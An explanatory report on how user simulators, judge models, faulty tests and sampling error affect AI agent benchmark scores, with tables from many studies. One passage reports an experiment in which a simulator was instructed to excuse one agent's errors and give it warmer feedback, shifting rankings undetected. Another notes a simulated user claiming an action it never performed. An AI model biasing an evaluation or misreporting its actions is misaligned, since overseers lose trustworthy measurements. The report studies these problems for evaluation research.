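Repeating the test averages out random variation in the simulator's replies, but not consistent behavior such as always volunteering the order number. Measuring how that behavior affects the score requires running the test with a different customer.

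### The same agent with different users

Three studies from 2026 kept the agent fixed and changed only the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) ran a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The gap of nearly 9 points is about three standard errors.

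*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven user simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The agent's mean reward over the four domains was 0.644 when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer and 0.796 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did, a gap of about 15 points. Each task ran once per simulator, but if all seven simulators were equivalent, chance would separate the highest and lowest by only about 6 points. The choice of simulator mattered much more in some domains than in others.

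| Domain | Tasks | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 0.588 | 0.886 | 0.298 |
| Airline | 50 | 0.640 | 0.920 | 0.280 |
| Telecom | 114 | 0.833 | 0.965 | 0.132 |
| Banking | 97 | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.046 |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with people. They recruited 451 participants online, gave them the customers' instructions and had three people attempt each of 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. The success rate with people has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap. But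 this gap is for the most favourable simulator, and the success rate with a typical one is closer to the rate with people.

Comparing average success rates can also make a simulator look too good, because errors on different tasks can cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues sorted 18 retail tasks into six groups by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, from never to always. They then measured

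$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate in group $i$ and $w_i$ is that group's share of the human conversations. The name stands for expected calibration error. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants from the United States and 50% of the time with the simulator, which looks like a small difference. The calibration error was 15.1 points. On the tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On the tasks with 60% success in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

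Part of the first discrepancy probably comes from the sorting. A task that fails in five simulated runs may still have some chance of success. If every success probability were equally common among all the tasks, those that failed five times would succeed in about 14% of further runs. This effect is far too small to explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

Results also differ between groups of people. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator that matches one group of customers fairly well can therefore still mislead a company that serves another.

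### What simulated customers do differently

Simulated customers tend to write complete, courteous messages, while people are often terse. The table compares people and a GPT-4o simulator in the experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| contain polite wording | 15.3 | 49.0 |
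| express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| propose a different approach or request | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed only those two things, and the conversation took eight turns. The simulator gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed its exact request, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while the simulator apologised and suggested a way to carry on.

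*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) also points out that the τ-bench simulator has instructions to end the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it doesn't give up the way an annoyed customer might.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents by disclosing information early, staying polite and rarely pushing back. This explanation is plausible, but experiments on single behaviours give it little support. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without premature disclosure by the simulator, within the same simulator and domain. Success rates were about 4 points lower on average with early disclosure, though the direction of the difference varied from case to case. The comparison is observational, and simulators may disclose more on harder tasks, but it gives no sign that early disclosure helps a strong agent succeed.

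The evidence on politeness is also weak. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly, the success rate on their 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. With five runs per task, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

People's mistakes may explain more of the gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, matched for task difficulty, and judged who caused each failure. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 49%, respectively. The samples are small, but they suggest that simulators are an easier test partly because simulators follow their instructions more carefully than people do.

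Whether that makes simulated scores too high depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that wants to know how often its customers will get what they need should count failures caused by customers. But the participants in these studies were acting out written instructions about orders they had never placed. Real customers don't have to remember a script, so they may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they may also be less patient. The agent's score with real customers could therefore differ from the 63.6% in the human study.

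### Making simulators more human

Trying to make the simulator behave more like a person can make the scores less accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted a GPT-5-mini simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

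In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods of giving simulators a personality, using 483 of the human conversations from that study. The agent succeeded in 61% of these conversations. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer and no added personality, the success rate differed from that by 21 percentage points. One method, PPol, scored highest on a measure of natural behaviour, but its success rate was 34 points off. The measure favours PPol, whose developers had optimised it for the same features. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which learns personalities from a large collection of conversations, reduced the error to 12 points with Gemini. It made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini, because the plain simulator was already within 9 points.

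A lower success rate does not prove that a simulator is realistic either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work by Naous and others in which assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when a model trained on real users' messages played the user, and interprets this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide weaknesses. But in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, all four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour produced lower success rates than human users did, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions. A simulator could even match the human success rate by accident if it were too helpful on some tasks and too confused on others.

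### Simulator failures that the reward misses

Jain and Sandhu checked whether each simulator followed the benchmark's instructions for the customer. A language model wrote four to eight criteria per task, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it, and then graded the conversations. A simulator's fidelity is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion. Fidelity doesn't measure how closely the simulator resembles a real customer.

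| Simulator | Agent's mean reward | Simulator's fidelity | Cost per conversation ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.014 |

In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions. The agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower when the simulator abandoned its goal or accepted something it should have refused. But premature disclosure, the most common violation, had little effect on the reward because the reward depends on the final database and the information in the agent's messages. A customer who gives all her details in the first message can lead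 to the same return as one who waits to be asked.

A simulator that discloses too much still changes what is being tested. Among successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions when the simulator did this, so an agent that is bad at gathering information could pass. In a more extreme case, Gemma-26B, playing the user, told the agent that it was switching off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so. The agent received full reward even though the simulated phone stayed in airplane mode.

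### Reward and human judgment

Participants in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues also judged whether the agent had completed their task. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check (a reward of 0) as successful. They rated 33% of those that passed (a reward of 1) as unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they were no more likely to rate a conversation as successful if it had passed the check.

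Some of this disagreement may come from correct refusals. When the policy forbids a request, the agent earns the reward by refusing it. Participants could answer that the task had failed because of a policy issue, and 81% of the conversations with that answer had a reward of 1. Errors in the benchmark may also contribute, since later reviews found tasks with faulty answers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that the reward misses much of what users care about. It does miss things such as effort and trust, and participants' ratings of efficiency and overall quality hardly differed between the two reward groups. But the participants may have been wrong about whether the task was done. Someone who forgets to mention the second item in an exchange may leave satisfied even though the database doesn't match the instructions. Someone may also believe an agent that says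 a refund succeeded when it went to the wrong card. The study doesn't show how often these mistakes happened, so the 70.6% can't be used to estimate how often the reward is wrong.

### Does the ranking of agents change?

The studies that had people play the user in τ-bench each tested a single agent, so they show how the user affects an agent's score but not whether the user affects rankings. An easy customer can change the ranking only by helping some agents more than others. That could well happen, because an agent that asks good questions should lose less when customers stop volunteering information. Kantharuban and Mueller say they didn't test whether a simulator with accurate success rates also ranks agents correctly.

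Three other studies compared rankings or ratings of several models. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or to write a document. Simulators then carried out the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the person it was imitating, with details such as how long that person's messages were.

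These correlations are weaker evidence about rankings than they seem. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. Hard problems may get low ratings from both people and simulators, which would raise the correlation even if the simulators ranked the assistants in the wrong order. For documents, people gave similar ratings to every assistant except two small Phi-3 models, so much of the agreement could come from distinguishing those two from the rest.

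*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling emotional situations, compares rankings more directly. Two simulators ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 excluding the models that served as simulators. Their rankings matched the ranking from human users less closely, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.70. Two models that the simulators ranked in the middle came first and second with human users, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 dropped several places. Agreement between simulators can therefore overstate how well either agrees with people, presumably because the simulators behave in similar ways.

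In the most recent comparison, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had simulators replay 351 real working sessions with new agents. In the original sessions, people had asked agents to build things like web apps and games. The researchers scored each agent by the user's reactions, adding a point when the user accepted the work or ended the session and subtracting one for a correction or rejection. They then compared the resulting ranking of nine agents with one based on real users' reactions.

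Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Compared with the reference ranking, tau was 0.67 for the best of six simulators and 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 5. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so without ties the best simulator reversed 6 pairs and Sonnet 5 reversed 10. Two unrelated rankings of nine agents would have about a 6% chance of a tau of 0.44 or higher. The reference ranking is also uncertain, and it reflects how satisfied users seemed, which may differ from how good the work was.

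Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also shifted agents' scores and ranks by instructing a simulator to excuse a chosen agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. None of four existing methods for checking simulators detected the change. The researchers' own ranking measure did, but the average decrease in agreement was only 0.04. Evaluators have reason to avoid using the same model as both user and agent, although the experiment doesn't show that simulators favour particular agents without being told to.

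The evidence suggests that evaluations with simulated users can usually distinguish strong agents from weak ones. There is too little evidence to show whether they can rank agents with similar scores, and none of it comes from τ-bench, where simulated users have the most influence on published results.

### When people use a model that does well alone

A randomized trial of medical advice shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

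When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but the results didn't predict the failures they saw with real people.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms or giving clear advice. The trial is still a strong reason not to infer a benefit to users from how well a model scores on its own. It provides less evidence about rankings, since the striking result is how far performance fell for all three models.

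### Using simulators and people together

The main argument for simulators is that they are cheaper than people. In the study by Dou and colleagues, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for writing, and took more than 20 minutes on average. The best simulators cost about $0.10 per conversation. A more expensive simulator isn't necessarily better. In the comparison by Jain and Sandhu, Gemma-31B followed its instructions more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a tenth of the price.

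Simulators are also easier to reuse under the same conditions. Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants with one fixed set of user profiles, which would be hard to do with people. Two participants who used the same assistant on the same writing topic or maths problem often had very different experiences. In 35% of the pairs who worked on the same maths problem, only one person reached the correct answer. A new group of participants could therefore change an assistant's score even if the assistant stayed the same.

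A cooperative simulator can be the right choice when the aim is to find out what an agent can do with a good user. *DV-World* (2026), which tests agents that make charts, uses GPT-5-mini as the user partly for this reason. Its developers found that agents' performance depended heavily on which model played the user, and they wanted a stable setting for measuring the upper limit of an agent's ability. A report should say that a score from such a test describes the agent's performance with that kind of user.

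Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several simulators. This shows whether a result depends on behavior peculiar to one simulator, but not whether it depends on behavior they all share. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore propose comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people as the users. This set would cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. Evaluators would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same.

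The human check has to be large enough to measure the difference between agents. Suppose one person attempts each of 50 tasks with each of two agents, and the agents succeed about 64% of the time. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, the 100 conversations would cost around $600, and the difference between the agents' success rates would have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. A check of that size could show that a simulator had reversed a very large lead, but it couldn't confirm a lead of 5 points. With 165 tasks and three people per task for each agent, the standard error would fall to about 3 points and the cost would rise to around $6,000.

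## How much uncertainty does the grader add?

Grading the same outputs again often moves a benchmark score by only a point or two. Using a different language model as the judge can move it by five points or more, and repairing faulty tests has moved some agents' scores by up to 12 points. Repeating the evaluation with the same grader doesn't reveal these larger errors.

### Four ways to grade

| Method | What it checks | Good work it can reject | Bad work it can accept |
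|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | How the agent's program behaves | Solutions that miss an unstated requirement | Incomplete solutions that the tests don't cover |
| Final-state check | The database or files after the run | A different but acceptable result | The right result, reached by breaking a rule |
| Rubric | A list of criteria | An answer that the criteria didn't foresee | An answer with an error that no criterion covers |
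| Judge model | Whatever its instructions ask for | Answers in a style it tends to mark down | Answers that are long or that it reads first |

Unit tests are short programs that run the agent's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task description didn't mention. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. The two reviews differed most on these weak tests, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

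A final-state check can also enforce an unstated rule. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task that an agent could pass only if it left a database file unchanged to the last byte, a requirement the instructions didn't mention. The opposite error is possible in τ-bench, where an agent can break the company's policy and still earn the reward.

A rubric score depends heavily on how the criteria are combined. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 209 long Chinese conversations with 6,317 yes-or-no criteria. In one conversation, the user mentions having a cat and asks for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later. An answer that includes lilies, which are toxic to cats, scores zero whatever else it gets right. GPT-5.5, the best model, scored 77.2% with partial credit but met every criterion in only 41.1% of its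 responses.

### Noise, severity and favouritism

A judge model can make several kinds of error that need different remedies. Noise is the variation in its marks when it grades the same answer repeatedly. Severity is a tendency to mark every system lower than other judges do. Favouritism is a tendency to mark particular systems higher than the judge's general severity would predict. Repeated grading averages out noise but leaves severity and favouritism unchanged. Severity, like any simple setting effect, cancels when the same judge marks every system in a comparison, but favouritism is an interaction between judge and system, so it can change the ranking.

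Noise in the grader's scores alone can hide small differences between models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 examples from each task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Scale, a company that supplies AI data and evaluations, reports much larger changes, of 10 to 15% from one day to the next, in its internal tests of a student assistant. Averaging three judges with differently worded instructions cut the variance by at least half. Some of the daily change may have come from updates to the judge model.

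Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity by having 12 models mark 977 Portuguese exam essays at least three times each. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the average marks of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. All the judges had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation would not have revealed the difference in severity. One or two gradings gave a fairly stable mark, but more gradings didn't bring it closer to the human one. The size of these effects may differ for agent runs, which are graded on other criteria.

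A very consistent judge can still be unfair, for example if it always chooses the first of two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts agreed almost perfectly when repeated but which had a severe position bias, meaning that they favoured an answer because of where it appeared.

### A limit that more tasks cannot remove

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured favouritism with about 350,000 judgments. The study paired each of 14 models with three prompts to make 42 systems. Each of nine judges marked each answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely.

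Because every judge marked the same answers, we can separate favouritism from severity and chance. A judge favours a system if it consistently gives that system higher marks than we would expect from the system's average across all judges and the judge's severity. The system-by-judge component is the variance of the differences between actual and expected marks, after allowing for chance.

Suppose a large panel would rate two chatbots equally, but an evaluator uses a single judge that rates chatbot A 0.3 points higher than chatbot B. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference might be 0.15, so A's lead would look uncertain. With 10,000 questions, it would fall to 0.015 and the lead would look certain. But the lead comes from the choice of judge, and another judge might put B ahead. Adding questions measures this judge's preference more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

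This limits the reliability coefficient, which is the share of observed variance between systems that would persist under new test conditions (here, new questions and a new judge). The table gives the limit for one judge and an unlimited number of questions. The last column includes three judges that few evaluators would choose: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge.

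| Source of questions | Limit, six current judges (95% interval) | Limit, all nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.87) | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 (0.71 to 0.90) | 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.95) | 0.79 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.95) | 0.75 |

With one current judge and unlimited MT-Bench questions, about a fifth of the variance between systems' scores would still come from the choice of judge. Averaging several judges' marks divides the system-by-judge variance by the number of judges, which Anand confirmed with panels of two and three. For MT-Bench with unlimited questions, using two judges would raise the share of variance not due to the choice of judge from 0.80 to about 0.89.

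The limit also depends on the judge's task. When four judges compared each answer with a fixed model's answer and chose the better one, the limit rose to 0.99, although this test covered only 11 systems. But the comparisons introduced a position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. Evaluators can largely remove this bias by judging every pair in both orders.

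Adding judges can't remove a preference they all share. On the three public benchmarks, longer answers tended to get higher marks, and length accounted for 13 to 17% of the variance between systems. In a separate test on summaries, going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking and the human experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

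Replacing the judge models with a few people wouldn't necessarily help. The human experts showed about three to five times as much favouritism as the judge models, relative to the real differences between the summarising systems.

### When judges agree on the order

Hy-MultiTurn seems to contradict Anand's result. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro grade 22 model configurations, and the three graders' rankings were almost identical, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.98. Their scores differed, mostly because Qwen was more lenient.

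| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Qwen 3.6 | Judge: DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.7 | 76.4 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 37.1 | 41.6 | 38.1 |
| Average of all 22 | 59.0 | 63.8 | 60.1 |

Qwen's marks averaged 4.8 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was 8.7 points. Switching the judge from GPT-5.2 to Qwen moved Opus 4.6 from seventh place to a tie for third, and from 1.2 points behind Opus 4.7 to 3.8 points ahead. The overall ranking hardly changed because the models' average scores were far apart, ranging from 39 to 77 with a standard deviation of 11 points. After removing each judge's general severity, the remaining judge-specific differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. By Anand's formula, the limit for a single judge is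 then about 0.99.

For the seven best models, whose averages lie between 71 and 77, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.86. The correlation between GPT-5.2's and Qwen's rankings of those seven is only 0.72. Judges can therefore agree almost perfectly on the order of a varied group of models and still disagree on the order of the best ones, which are often the models a buyer is choosing between.

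The grading method probably helped as well. Ye and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision on each specific criterion, while Anand's main experiment asked for one overall mark, which leaves more room for a judge's preferences. A program graded 35 of the 209 tasks, so those scores couldn't differ between judges.

Neither study suggests that judges mainly favour models from their own company. Ye and colleagues estimated the advantage for same-company models at 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, and Anand found that it explained less than 5% of the system-by-judge component.

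### What changes when a benchmark gets a new judge

MultiChallenge, Scale's test of multi-turn conversation, grades each task with a yes-or-no question about the model's final reply. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a revision that made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge, which raised agreement with human graders by more than five percentage points. Gupta and Siegel also revised 54 tasks, tightening the grading questions and removing cases in which several responses could plausibly count as correct. Two sensible judges can grade the same reply differently when the task is ambiguous, so a better judge can't remove all of the disagreement.

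After the revision, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.67%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 63.41%. Gupta and Siegel say the changes didn't alter the benchmark's fundamental difficulty, but they give no before-and-after scores for the same model. If a new model beats an old model's pre-revision score, the gain could come from the model, the judge or the revised tasks.

Evaluators can measure the effect of changing the judge by having the old and new judges grade the same saved answers. A small set may be enough to detect large changes. In Sunkavalli's experiment, new versions of the judge models shifted average marks by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and grading a fixed set of 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts.

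### Repairing faulty tests

Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them to make version 2.1. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the test disagreed. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. In 29%, the task didn't provide enough memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one problem.

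The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The 12-point change is the largest of 19 and probably includes some luck, so the trend across all the agents is a better guide. On that trend, an agent with 60% on the old version would score about 64 or 65% on the new one. The solve rates for five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Some other tasks became stricter, and the two weakest agents lost points overall.

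Even on the repaired benchmark, more than half of the failed runs ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2 at the standard time limit, but allowing up to 32 times as much time removed most of that gap. Part of a scaffold's apparent effect on ability can therefore be an effect on speed.

Removing suspect tasks has a larger effect than repairing them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major problems in 25.7% of them. Removing every flagged task raised average scores by nearly 10 points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, but removing tasks that most agents fail will raise scores whether or not the tasks are faulty. Some systems moved by eight places on SWE-bench Verified,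 though places 4 to 15 in the new ranking spanned only 0.8 points.

A faulty answer key can favour particular systems, just as a judge can. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, and agents' rankings changed by up to nine places. In several tasks, the reference answers wrongly counted duplicate entries. One agent had lost credit for correct queries, while another had gained it for making the same mistake as the key.

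Many audits look only for mistakes that lower scores, where the grader rejected correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs, all graded as failures. Finding incorrect work that the grader accepted requires checking the successes too.

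## How is the error bar on a single score calculated?

The error bar on a benchmark score usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives a 95% confidence interval. The standard error depends on whether the evaluator is making a claim about the benchmark's own tasks or about similar tasks. With ten runs of each task, the error bar for the first claim can be about a third as wide as for the second.

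### These tasks, or tasks like them?

The evaluator first chooses whether to measure benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. A developer who moves an agent to a different server and reruns SWE-bench Verified wants benchmark accuracy, which covers only these exact tasks, so only the variation from run to run counts as error. A company that wants to know how well the agent fixes bugs in general needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider error bar.

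*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for 22 models. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the paper, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that conclusions should then generally hold for a new test with the same distribution of difficulty. But benchmark developers rarely draw tasks at random, and *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska and colleagues, 2024) objects that the population of interest differs from one use to another. The standard error accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn,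 but not for the possibility that a company's own bugs are unlike the ones in SWE-bench.

### One run of unrelated tasks

The formulas in this and the next two parts are standard in other sciences, and Miller brought them into language model evaluation in 2024. If a benchmark has $n$ independent tasks with scores $s_i$ and mean $\bar s$, the standard error for new tasks is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,.$$

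When every task is pass/fail and the agent solves a share $p$ of the $n$ tasks, the standard error is almost exactly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.344\times0.656/500}$, or 2.1 percentage points. This already includes run-to-run variation, because the result of a single attempt at a randomly drawn task depends on both which task was drawn and chance in that attempt.

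The short formula doesn't work for partial credit. If every task scores 0.5, the scores don't vary, but $p(1-p)$ is still 0.25. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the short formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

One run isn't enough to calculate the standard error for repeated runs on the same tasks, because it doesn't show which results would change on a second attempt. The 2.1 points is only an upper limit on that standard error.

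### Related tasks

Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, called clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five questions about different passages. The clustered standard error allows for this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}\,.$$

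The inner sum adds up the differences between each score in cluster $c$ and the overall mean. Positive and negative differences tend to cancel if the scores in a cluster are unrelated, but if the scores rise and fall together, the sum is large in magnitude, and squaring it gives it more weight.

Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, and the questions come in 20 groups of five. The formula for independent questions gives a standard error of 5 points. If the model gets all five questions right or all five wrong in each group, each inner sum is 2.5 or −2.5, and the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{20\times 6.25}/100$, or 11.2 points, the same as for 20 independent questions.

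Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table gives the number of independent questions that would give a standard error equal to the clustered one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | SE if independent | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
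|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less precise.

It isn't always obvious which tasks are related. Siska and colleagues found that models' results were correlated across the prompts in major benchmarks, partly because some prompts had similar meanings and partly because models shared certain weaknesses. Some SWE-bench tasks come from the same program, such as Django, so the 2.1 points calculated above may be too low.

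### Several runs of each task

When an agent attempts each task several times, the evaluator can separate two kinds of variation. Each task has an expected score, which is the average the agent would get over endless attempts. The between-task variance, $\sigma_B^2$, is the variance of these expected scores. The within-task variance, $\sigma_W^2$, is the variance of repeated attempts at one task, averaged over tasks. With $n$ independent tasks and $m$ runs of each, the standard errors are

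$$\text{SE}_{\text{new tasks}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/m}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{same tasks}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_W^2/m}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Extra runs reduce only the within-task part of the error. If the score is an estimate for the same tasks, this is the only error, so enough runs can make it arbitrarily small. If the score is an estimate for new tasks, the standard error can't fall below $\sigma_B/\sqrt n$ without more tasks. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the same two-level model for benchmarks, in which each prompt has its own probability of a correct answer.

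For example, Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on 500 SWE-bench tasks, using the R2E-Gym scaffold. The model solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs.

That standard deviation is the standard error of one run on the same tasks, so $\sigma_W^2/500=0.015^2$ and the within-task variance $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.1125. The total variance of a pass/fail result is $0.344\times0.656$, or 0.2257. Subtracting the within-task variance leaves a between-task variance of about 0.113, which is almost the same size.

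| Runs per task | SE for new tasks (points) | SE for the same tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 0 |

With ten runs, the 95% interval is 31.3% to 37.5% for new tasks and 33.3% to 35.5% for the same tasks. The same-task interval uses a multiplier of 2.26, from Student's t-distribution, instead of 1.96, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. With three runs, the multiplier would be 4.30.

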